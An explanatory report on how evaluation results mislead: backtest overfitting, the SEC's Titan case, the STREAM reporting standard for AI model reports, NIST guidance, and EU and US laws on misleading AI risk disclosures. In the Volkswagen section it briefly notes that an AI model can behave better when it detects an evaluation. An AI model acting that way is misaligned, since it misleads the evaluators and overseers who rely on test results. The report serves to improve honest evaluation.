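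Another method estimates the *probability of backtest overfitting*. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a study of trading strategies found with the help of language models, divides the price history into 16 blocks. It uses eight to pick the best strategy and the other eight to rank that strategy against the others, then repeats this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks. The probability of overfitting is the share of these trials in which the winner does no better than the median strategy on the other blocks. A result near 50% means picking the winner was no better than picking a strategy at random.

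Both corrections fail if the researcher leaves out some of the strategies tried. If a researcher tests 1,000 strategies and reports only ten, the result will look too favorable even though the formula is sound. *What survives honest evaluation?* addresses this by recording every strategy in a ledger and requiring the calculation to include them all. The ledger guards against forgotten strategies, but an outsider still has to trust that every backtest was recorded.

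Many published claims are made without these corrections. According to *Learning the dynamics of technical trading strategies* (2019), Bailey and colleagues heavily criticised studies that claimed to have found profitable trading strategies after testing them only on the prices used to choose them.

### The SEC's marketing rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) amended its marketing rule for investment advisers in December 2020, the first substantive change since 1961 according to the National Law Review. Advisers may advertise *hypothetical performance*, meaning results that no actual client account earned, such as those from a backtest, only if they first adopt policies designed to prevent misleading claims. Advertisements must also present performance results in a "fair and balanced" way, according to Mayer Brown's *US SEC Brings First Marketing Rule Action* (2023). An adviser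 that showed only its best fund or its best year would have trouble meeting that standard, even if every figure were correct.

The SEC (2023) announced the first enforcement case that August, against Titan Global Capital Management, a New York firm that sells investment strategies through a mobile app. Titan's website advertised "annualized" results of up to 2,700% for its cryptocurrency strategy. The figure assumed that the strategy's performance in its first three weeks would continue for a year. If Titan compounded the returns, a three-week gain of about 21% would produce that figure. Such a calculation can be arithmetically correct, but three weeks of cryptocurrency prices are almost useless for predicting the following 49.

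The SEC found that the advertisements were misleading because they left out this assumption and other material information, and that Titan had not adopted the required policies. Without admitting or denying the findings, Titan agreed to pay a penalty of $850,000 and to give up a further $192,454, including interest. The settlement also covered other violations, so these sums do not show what the penalty would be for a misleading number alone.

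A firm violates the rule if it advertises a hypothetical result without the required policies. The rule is useful because the regulator doesn't have to prove that the strategy was bad or that the firm meant to deceive.

### Volkswagen and tobacco

Volkswagen and the tobacco companies deceived the public deliberately, but in many of the statistical cases people did not intend to mislead. A consultancy hired by the FBI to explain the hair testimony mainly blamed weak leadership and overconfident laboratory managers, and people who overfit a backtest often believe the misleading result themselves.

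McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen as a company that deliberately manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. The cars' software fully switched on the pollution controls only when it recognised the conditions of an official test, so the cars emitted far more on the road. Better statistics could not have exposed this, because repeating the laboratory test would only have measured the same misleading result more precisely. An AI model can likewise behave better when it detects an evaluation, even if no one at its developer intended this.

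McCaslin and colleagues write that the tobacco industry falsely promoted the safety of smoking for decades, supported by flawed research and selective funding of sympathetic scientists. Selective funding can mislead even when every scientist is honest. Suppose 20 teams study a harmful product, and each study is so small that it has only a 25% chance of detecting the harm. About 15 teams will find nothing significant. If the manufacturer funds only those 15 to continue and publicises their papers, the published research will look reassuring even though every number in it is accurate. Readers could tell from the error bars how weak each study was, but not how the manufacturer had chosen which teams to support.

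### How the problems came to light

Most of these problems came to light through evidence that the people making the claims did not control:

| Case | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|
| Hair testimony | Exonerations, then a review of court transcripts |
| Backtest overfitting | Results on prices that played no part in choosing the strategy |
| Titan | A regulator's investigation of claims on a public website |
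| Volkswagen | Outside researchers who measured exhaust on the road |
| Tobacco | Internal documents that companies had to release in lawsuits |

Vioxx belongs partly with tobacco, since a subpoena produced the memorandum about the missing heart attacks.

Disclosure rules can still work well when a claim depends on a fact that its author knows and has no strong reason to hide. A reader who learns that a 2,700% return comes from three weeks of data, or that a strategy was the best of 1,000, can discount the claim without further investigation. But a company that intends to deceive will give false answers. Volkswagen could have completed the most detailed reporting checklist for its emissions tests and still concealed the software.

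Honest people also can't disclose what they haven't measured. A hair examiner required to state the method's error rate could only have said it was unknown. That answer would have helped jurors, but finding the rate required a test, so PCAST demanded one. Similarly, requiring traders to report how many strategies they tried is of little use unless they keep count from the start.

This comparison probably makes self-reporting look worse than it is, because failures of disclosure become famous and no one hears about a firm that corrects a claim to avoid revealing a weak basis for it. Firms do sometimes report themselves. Titan told the SEC that it had failed to obtain client signatures for some transactions, though the SEC does not credit it with reporting the misleading advertisements.

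An independent record also helps only if people can obtain it. Court reporters, not FBI examiners, write trial transcripts, but the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the FBI Laboratory had difficulty obtaining them to monitor its examiners. The GAO recommended routinely recording which court heard each case and whom to ask for the transcript.

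## What would the proposed AI reporting standards make developers disclose?

AI developers usually know facts that their readers don't, just as Titan knew it had only three weeks of data. Reporting standards for AI consist largely of lists of such facts, such as how many times the developer ran a test, whether the safeguards were on and when the developer chose the passing score.

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard with 28 criteria, in 2025. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 covers benchmarks of chemical and biological skills, though they think much of it would also suit tests of cybersecurity or AI research. They wanted developers to describe what they already do, with little work beyond what a rigorous test requires. The model report itself must contain all the information. For example, a report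 fails the criteria on baselines if it leaves out experts' scores, even if the paper that introduced the benchmark gives them.

STREAM rates only how well a developer reports a test, so a developer could run a badly designed test and still satisfy every criterion by describing it fully. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

### What the 28 criteria cover

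Three criteria concern *threat relevance*. The developer has to name the kind of attacker it has in mind, the kind of weapon, and the skill the model might supply. It also has to say which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks that skill, and whether it chose them before or after running the test. Finally, it has to print an example question with an answer, though it may black out dangerous details. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues redact the pathogen and the protocol but still report that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty.

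Nine criteria cover *test construction and grading*. A developer that used only some of a benchmark's questions must give the original number and explain how it picked the subset. All developers must describe who wrote and checked the answer key. If people graded the answers, the developer must report the graders' qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If an AI model graded them, the developer must identify that model, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of experts.

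McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders favour models from their own family, so it matters how the graders' marks compare with experts' marks. But one of the statistics they accept for this comparison is the Spearman rank correlation, which compares only the order of the marks. A grader that marked every answer ten points higher than the experts did would still have a perfect correlation with them.

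The three criteria on *elicitation* cover which version of the model was tested, which safeguards were active and how the developer drew out the model's abilities. For full credit, the developer must report details such as the compute limit, the temperature and, if possible, example prompts. If it tested only an earlier version, it must estimate how that version's abilities differ from those of the released model.

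Three more criteria cover *model performance*. The table shows what a developer must report for these and for the criterion on falsification, which belongs to the group on interpretation:

| Criterion | Minimum (half a point) | Full credit (one point) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the scores | Suitable statistics, such as the mean or the maximum | The same in text, a table or a labelled graph, with a reason for the choice |
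| Uncertainty and number of runs | A standard error, or a confidence interval with its confidence level | Also the number of runs, with the uncertainty in text, a table or a labelled graph |
| Alternative conditions | Results with major changes that affect safety, such as different safeguards or tools, or a statement that the developer tried none | Summary statistics for each condition, or an explanation of why there are none |
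| Falsification | The results or other evidence that could have significantly changed the conclusion | Also whether the developer pre-registered this, in public or with a credible third party |

A developer can earn full credit for some of these items by disclosing that it did not do something, for example by explaining why it tried no alternative conditions or stating that it registered nothing in advance. This is reasonable in a reporting standard, because readers who learn that a threshold was set after the results were known can give it less weight. But a high STREAM score does not show that the developer pre-registered anything.

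Five criteria concern *baselines*. Three apply when people took the test, and two apply when nobody did and the developer needs to compare the model with something else, often an earlier model. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each model looks acceptable beside the last while absolute skill rises to a dangerous level. If each of five successive models may score 4 points above the one before, the fifth can score 20 points above the original without failing any comparison.

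The five criteria on *interpretation* apply once to the whole report. Besides giving the conditions for falsification, the developer must connect its conclusion to the evidence and describe any notable disagreement among those who assessed it. It must predict how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people find new ways to use it, and also within 12 to 24 months if anyone will be able to download the model. It must state how long its safety team had to consider the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues added this requirement because developers have sometimes allowed only hours or days.

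### What a full score can leave out

STREAM applies to the tests in a report. A developer that ran eight tests and described five of them perfectly would lose no credit for omitting the other three, unless those were important to its conclusion. For full credit on elicitation, the developer must explain how it designed its prompts, but no criterion requires it to say how many prompts and settings it tried. Readers would need that number to correct for selection, as with the 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena.

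The developer also chooses what kind of error bar to report. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good practice with an invented model that averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. In the example for a neighbouring criterion, that model's scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Dividing 8.2 by √10 gives a standard error of 2.6 points, and the published interval extends two standard errors either side of the average.

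The interval therefore seems to cover only how much the model varies between runs, not the variation from which questions are on the test. In NIST's terms, it fits benchmark accuracy but is too narrow for generalized accuracy. A developer could follow the example, get full credit and still publish an error bar that is too narrow for its claim.

### Three reports from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three model reports from the spring of 2025. All three had helped to write the standard. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and the whole group then settled disagreements. They also sent their judgements to the companies and invited objections. The scores below count every criterion that a report satisfied at least partly:

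| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria apply only to certain tests, such as those with human graders. In McCaslin and colleagues' view, a report must fully meet every criterion to allow independent scrutiny, so all three fell well short.

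The developers could have done much better by copying one another. A report that handled each criterion as well as the best of their three reports did would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully. For example, all three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its results, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave scores from human experts.

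Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers saw steady progress but could not tell that the model had reached expert level. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the chart to show how much this kind of omission can matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison is unfair to the experts on the virology test, because they took a harder version than Gemini did.

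The choice of version also affected OpenAI's results on that test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends asking for every correct answer, which is much harder. When SecureBio tested the models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to show this difference. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have mentioned departing from it, but the case shows why readers need to know which version a developer used.

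None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria, which include giving an example question, fully describing the elicitation and stating what would have falsified the conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, gave no example from its private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, so readers can't tell whether the questions require a model to recall facts or to plan. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain how a different combination of results would have changed its verdict. OpenAI had set "indicative thresholds" internally. By September 2026 it was publishing a numerical threshold for every biology test in its card for GPT-6 Astra, which is part of what Reed and colleagues had asked for.

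Three reports are too few to describe the industry. Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed, and some other companies had published no report or too little to score. All three also came out before STREAM existed, so the results don't show how developers respond to the standard. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and recommend repeating the exercise on newer ones.

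### Official guidance

Guidance from government bodies covers more subjects than STREAM but is less exact about what to publish. Canada's ISED asks for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. NIST released a draft called AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is voluntary and covers benchmarks that a computer can run and mark. Its three parts deal with choosing the test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

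According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST names influences on results that an error bar may not account for, such as the prompt's format, in addition to chance in the model's answers and in the choice of items. Evaluators should consider publishing results for each item as well as the average, which would let outsiders make paired comparisons. NIST lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice and advises evaluators to qualify their claims.

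The Princeton researchers support these items but object that accuracy alone doesn't show how reliable a model is. Suppose one model always solves the same 70% of tasks, while another has a 70% chance of solving each task. A single run gives them the same score. If each model tries every task five times, the first solves 70% of the tasks all five times and the second only 17%. A company could avoid using the first model for the tasks it fails, but it could not predict when the second would fail.

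In their study of 14 models, the researchers found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary. The draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators that builds on the NIST draft. The Network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. The guide recommends reporting every result with a standard error, a confidence interval or a credible interval. It also tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. This record would fill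 the gap in STREAM if evaluators let readers see it.

The Network also describes how evaluators can reduce selection effects when looking for the best prompts. They split the test into three parts: a handful of items for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. Nobody looks at the final part until tuning is over, so the final score isn't inflated by choosing settings that happened to suit particular questions.

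Setting items aside for tuning makes the final score less precise. On a test with 500 items and a score of 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. If only 100 to 150 items remain for the final score, it rises to between 4.1 and 5 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large test can use a smaller share for tuning. For a small test written by experts, an evaluator may have to choose between a precise score with some selection bias and an unbiased score with a wide error bar.

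| | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | NIST (draft AI 800-2) | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests covered | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Automated benchmarks | Automated benchmarks |
| Error bars | Needed even for partial credit | Covered under statistical analysis | Recommended |
| Results for each item | One example item | Consider publishing them | Keep full logs |
| Interpretation | Five criteria | Qualify claims | Out of scope |

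The Network's guide does not cover interpretation, so an evaluator could follow it completely and still draw an unjustified conclusion from a good test. The guide also excludes uplift studies and refers readers elsewhere for advice on them.

NIST is also preparing templates for public documents about AI models and datasets. Amironesei and Dunietz published a draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, in July 2026. NIST plans to revise the draft and then submit it to the process that produces international standards. The word "shall" in the draft only defines what an organisation must do before it can claim to conform.

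The draft covers models but not the systems around them, including the separate classifiers that screen a model's answers. Developers often rely on these classifiers to argue that a model is safe to release, yet a complete document about the model might not describe them. Amironesei and Dunietz explained that documentation practices for whole systems are less mature, and they invited comments on where to draw the boundary between model and system.

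### Pre-registering a test that anyone can rerun

Registration is more meaningful for a drug trial than for a benchmark, because a trial can't be repeated quickly. A developer can run a benchmark in private, see the score, register a threshold that the model passes and then run the benchmark again. The registration would come before the published run, but the developer would already know roughly what the result would be.

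A registered threshold also means little unless the plan states how many runs will count and how the developer will combine them. Suppose a developer registers that a score below 60% rules out a dangerous skill, and its model averages 62%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. One run has a 25% chance of falling below 60%. If the developer may make five runs and publish any one of them, the chance that at least one falls below 60% is 77%.

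The Network calls pre-registration best practice. It says evaluators should write, review and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model for testing. An outside evaluator can do this easily because it doesn't have the model yet. A developer could do something similar by registering the analysis for its next model before training it. STREAM already requires a prediction of when a future model might reach an important threshold, so a developer could publish the analysis plan with that prediction.

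This would still leave developers some room to choose. They test unfinished versions during training, so they may know how a model is doing long before the official test. A plan written months earlier may also call for prompts or tools that don't suit the new model, and sticking to them could make a dangerous model look weak. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to change its registered interpretation if it discloses the change. An outside body could also keep some questions secret until the final test to prevent the developer from practicing on them.

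Reed and colleagues acknowledge that many developers weigh the evidence as a whole and can't easily turn that judgement into a rule. They propose that developers register an indicative list of results that would suggest a higher risk than expected, without promising to act on it. Readers could then see if a developer ignored its own list.

The registered rule must also account for uncertainty. Otherwise, a small study can pass just because its estimate falls below the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer registers five warning signs, any three of which would put the model in a higher risk category. One sign is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices. If 6 of 20 novices complete a task without the model and 11 of 20 with it, the uplift is 25 points, so the sign is absent. But the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 55 points, so the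 study is compatible with an uplift far above 30.

### "No significant uplift", rewritten

A developer might summarise an uplift study in one sentence: "The model showed no significant uplift." Version 1 of STREAM doesn't formally cover such studies, but McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run them and added provisional advice. They ask for details of the task, the participants, their training in using AI, the safeguards on the model and any breaches of the rules. They also want the developer to be clear about what the study had enough power to show. Combining this advice with STREAM's criteria on uncertainty, alternative conditions and falsification gives a disclosure like the following, in which every detail is invented:

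> Through advertisements, we recruited 120 people with science degrees but no laboratory experience. We randomly assigned 60 to use the internet alone and 60 to use the internet and the model. We tested the released version with its safeguards turned off. Both groups had three hours of training in using AI tools, ten days for the task, the same hourly pay and a bonus for finishing. Biologists helped us design the task, a harmless substitute for one step in making a known virus. The task does not show how people would manage the other steps. With the model, 14 of 60 people finished (23%), compared with 9 of 60 without it (15%). The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6 to 22. Monitoring software showed that four people in the internet group had used a chatbot, and two of them finished. Leaving out those four raises the difference to 11 points, with an interval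 from −3 to 25. Before the study, we registered with a government AI institute that we would treat a rise of 15 points as dangerous and would rule it out only if the whole interval lay below 15. The study had about a 50% chance of detecting a rise of that size. Because the interval extends above 15, we cannot rule out the dangerous capability, and we are keeping our stricter safeguards. An interval that ended below 15 points would have changed this decision. Our safety team had two weeks to review the results and recorded no disagreements.

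The original sentence is accurate, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. But it would also be accurate for a study in which 15% of 1,100 people finished with the model and 15% of another 1,100 finished without it. That study's interval would run from about −3 to 3 points, which really would rule out a rise of 15 points. Readers can tell the two studies apart only if the developer reports the interval.

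The people in the internet group who used a chatbot made the two groups more alike, so the main result may understate the uplift. Excluding them could also bias the result, because people who break a rule may differ from those who follow it. Reporting both figures lets readers see that the conclusion is the same either way. Readers can also see from the statement about power that the study was too small from the start. It would have needed about 118 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 30%.

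The developer in this example would have known nearly all of these facts by the end of the study, but it had to arrange the registered rule and the monitoring beforehand. A reporting standard rates only the report, but it can also influence how people run the study, because they would be embarrassed to leave some answers blank.

### Filling in the boxes

A developer could respond to any of these standards with as little information as possible. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they rejected "Does it describe how the test was developed?", which a developer can answer with a paragraph that reveals nothing. They favoured questions such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, which calls for a yes or a no.

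The more obvious problem in the 2025 reports was that developers had omitted information the checklist asks for. Some of the missing facts, such as the number of questions or the experts' scores, were in the papers that introduced the benchmarks. Adding them would have taken a few sentences and, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have changed what a reader would conclude about the model. So even following the checklist mechanically would have made the reports more informative.

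Those reports can't show how developers will write once they are using the checklist. CONSORT's record in medicine suggests that they will add the easy items first. Most medical authors came to report confidence intervals for null results, but few interpreted them. AI developers may similarly add error bars long before they explain what result would have changed their minds. Time pressure makes this more likely. Amironesei and Dunietz note that thorough documentation takes staff time and can delay a release, although it can also save work later by making information easier to find.

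Scoring reports by the number of criteria they satisfy could encourage the same habit, because every criterion counts equally. Suppose one developer omits its graders' qualifications and another omits the uncertainty in its main result. Both lose one point, but the second omission could hide that the test was too small to support the developer's claim. A reader who saw only the totals could not tell which report had that problem.

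## What does the law require, and can it punish a misleading report?

The STREAM standard is voluntary, so a developer that leaves out an error bar loses only a point. Since 2024, however, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some AI developers to report on how dangerous their models are. None of these laws expressly requires a confidence interval, but they restrict misleading reports to varying degrees, as do older laws on advertising and selling shares.

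A hypothetical case helps to compare them. A developer tests whether its model can plan a biological attack. It gives the model the same 100 tasks in ten configurations, which differ in their prompts and tools. The success rate averages 20% across the configurations, which is the level the developer treats as dangerous. The model report gives only the lowest of the ten results: "The model solved 14% of tasks, below our threshold of 20%."

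The figure is true, but if the ten configurations are equally good and their chance errors are independent, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 14% through luck alone. The 95% Wilson interval around 14% runs from 9% to 22%, so even on its own, this result does not rule out a true rate of 20%.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, then assess and reduce the risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. The experts who led the drafting call the code "a voluntary tool" in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's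 website. Meta declined to sign it in July 2025. Developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

A signatory must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. It must also compare scores between versions of the model, between test settings and, where applicable, with human baselines. The signatory must justify its view that the risk is acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The requirement to describe those conditions is close to STREAM's criterion on falsification.

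The Model Report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These help the AI Office see what the test involved, but five are too few to check a score. If a model succeeds on 14% of attempts, five random samples will all be failures nearly half the time.

Appendix 3 of the code requires three kinds of rigour. *Internal validity* means that results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from flaws in method that could undermine them. *External validity* means that they are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. *Reproducibility* means that other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. The code's glossary lists large enough samples and measuring statistical significance and power only as examples of how a developer might demonstrate internal validity. A developer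 could instead choose others from the list, such as inspecting the model's outputs in detail.

In the invented case, the developer would break its commitments if it sent the AI Office only the 14% score, because the other nine scores are relevant results from other test settings. Omitting the interval is less clearly a breach, since the code does not require one. But the developer must keep a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in its assessment, and an interval that reaches 22% leaves no margin below 20%.

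The public might still see only the 14%, because a signatory has to publish a summary of its Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary can describe the results at a high level.

A weak test can also release a developer from some duties. A model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one needs no outside evaluation or published summary. To qualify, it must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". Suppose the earlier model's true accuracy on a dangerous skill is 83% and the new one's is 87%. On a single 100-item benchmark, the new model would still score no higher about one time in four if the chance errors are independent. The code reduces this problem by requiring the comparison to hold on every relevant benchmark and by telling developers to allow for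 measurement error, but it lets them decide how much to allow.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has to show a breach of the AI Act, because breaking the code is not itself an offence. Nor is following the code conclusive proof of compliance. A developer breaches the Act if it gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, even through negligence. If the Commission formally asked for every result on the biological test and the developer again sent only the 14%, the case would be fairly simple.

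### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure. With each new model, they must publish a short transparency report that gives facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

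SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

SB 53 contains no rule about sample sizes, intervals or the number of runs. Disclosure that matches the industry's best practices is "encouraged, but not required", so the sentence about the 14% would probably satisfy the law as a summary of that test.

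The developer could still break the law by misleading people. SB 53 prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a frontier model or about how the developer manages that risk. The ban does not apply if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless developer may still violate it.

A court might treat the two omissions in the invented case differently. A developer that knew the average was 20% would struggle to show that it was reasonable to offer the lowest of ten results as evidence of safety. But it could defend leaving out the interval by pointing to industry custom, since many developers publish scores without one.

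A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If the developer chooses to promise confidence intervals in its framework, the state can penalise it for leaving them out. This gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Frontier developers with lower revenue are also subject to the ban on misleading statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to the bill added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

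New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definitions of a frontier model and of catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to publish the same summaries. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

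The amendment also changed the ban on misleading statements. The National Law Review describes the earlier ban as covering "knowingly" false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents that the act requires. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops both "knowingly" and "omissions" from the ban and follows California's wording and exception instead. The state no longer has to prove that a developer knew its statement was misleading. But in the invented case, the Attorney General would now have to argue that the sentence about the 14% was itself misleading because of what the developer had left out.

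New York could require statistical detail under its act without another vote by legislators. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules to implement the act, and may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. A rule requiring developers to state how many configurations they tested seems to fit that purpose.

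### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The law's definitions, summaries and ban on misleading statements closely match California's. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that only Illinois requires large developers to have an annual independent audit, starting on 1 January 2028.

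Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the whole section on frameworks and transparency reports, which includes the ban on misleading statements. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the published documents. An auditor who examined the biological test could discover the other nine results. But the act does not require developers to publish those results, so the auditor would have to decide whether publishing only the 14% result was misleading. The developer must publish the audit report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

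Illinois also requires risk assessment summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". This makes reports easier to compare but does not add any numbers to them, since a file that contains only "14%" is as machine-readable as one that contains all ten results.

Two California bills also began as proposals for outside checks on AI. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 started as a plan for a public register of AI auditors.

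| Law | What developers must report about dangerous capabilities | Are error bars required? | Who enforces it, and the maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the code | All relevant results to the AI Office, and in some cases a public summary | No, but statistical significance and power are examples of rigour | European Commission: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
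| California SB 53 | Public summaries from developers with revenue above $500 million | No | Attorney General: $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | No, but the regulator may consider more reporting requirements | Attorney General: $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same in machine-readable form, with a yearly audit | No | Attorney General: $1 million, then $3 million |

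For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million state penalty is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum would be $600 million, or 3%. Members of the public cannot sue for the states' civil penalties. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, while California lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

The state bans on misleading statements also cover only statements about catastrophic risk and how developers manage it. If a developer privately tests 27 versions of a model and advertises the best score as proof that the model writes better code than its rivals, none of the three state laws is likely to apply.

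### Advertising law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. A claim or an omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it, a requirement called *substantiation*. How much evidence they need depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing the claim and what experts in the field consider adequate. An advertiser that cites a particular level of proof, for example by writing "tests show", must have at least that level.

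This suits statistical overstatement better than the state AI laws do, because the FTC can consider the impression a true number creates. If the developer in the invented case used the 14% to sell its model as safe, its own files would contain nine results that undermined the claim. A missing interval could also matter if customers would take the sentence to mean that the true rate is below 20%. The developer might reply that its model report is a technical document, not an advertisement, but that argument would be weaker if the same number appeared in a launch post beside the prices.

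In April 2025 the FTC announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool relied on a model trained only to classify academic writing, and that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general content. Workado agreed to an order that bars it from making such claims without reliable evidence. The FTC usually cannot impose a fine for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but it can seek penalties if a company breaks an order.

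States have their own consumer laws. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised that its medical software produced fewer than one "severe hallucination" in 100,000. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 outputs with no severe hallucinations to support that figure with 95% confidence. Pieces denied wrongdoing. The settlement requires the company to explain what such measures mean and how it calculates them, or to have an independent auditor substantiate them.

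In both cases, officials doubted that the number was accurate. Punishing a developer for publishing an accurate score without its interval would go further, because the regulator would have to show that the omission changed what customers understood. The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it had opened an inquiry into AI developers, but this does not establish that any of them broke the law.

A company can also sue a rival under the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and false advertising, if the rival's advertising misrepresents either company's products. A developer that lost customers to an unfair benchmark comparison would have a reason to sue and the expertise to find the flaw, but it might hesitate if its own comparisons had similar flaws.

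### Securities law

Investors also rely on claims about AI models. The SEC penalised Titan under its marketing rule, which applies to investment advisers, but the general ban on securities fraud covers any company, including a private one raising money. Under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, a company may not make an untrue statement of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, or leave out a material fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading.

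In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from silence and held that a company does not violate this part of Rule 10b-5 merely by saying nothing. A company that never mentioned its biological tests would therefore be safer under the rule than one that published the lowest score and hid the others.

Publishing the 14% alone looks like a half-truth, but investors would also have to prove that the missing results mattered to the company's value, for example because a dangerous model's release might be delayed. They would have to show that the company meant to deceive them or, in most courts, was reckless, and that the misleading report caused their losses. Hiding nine results might meet that standard, but leaving out a confidence interval, as many other developers do, usually would not.

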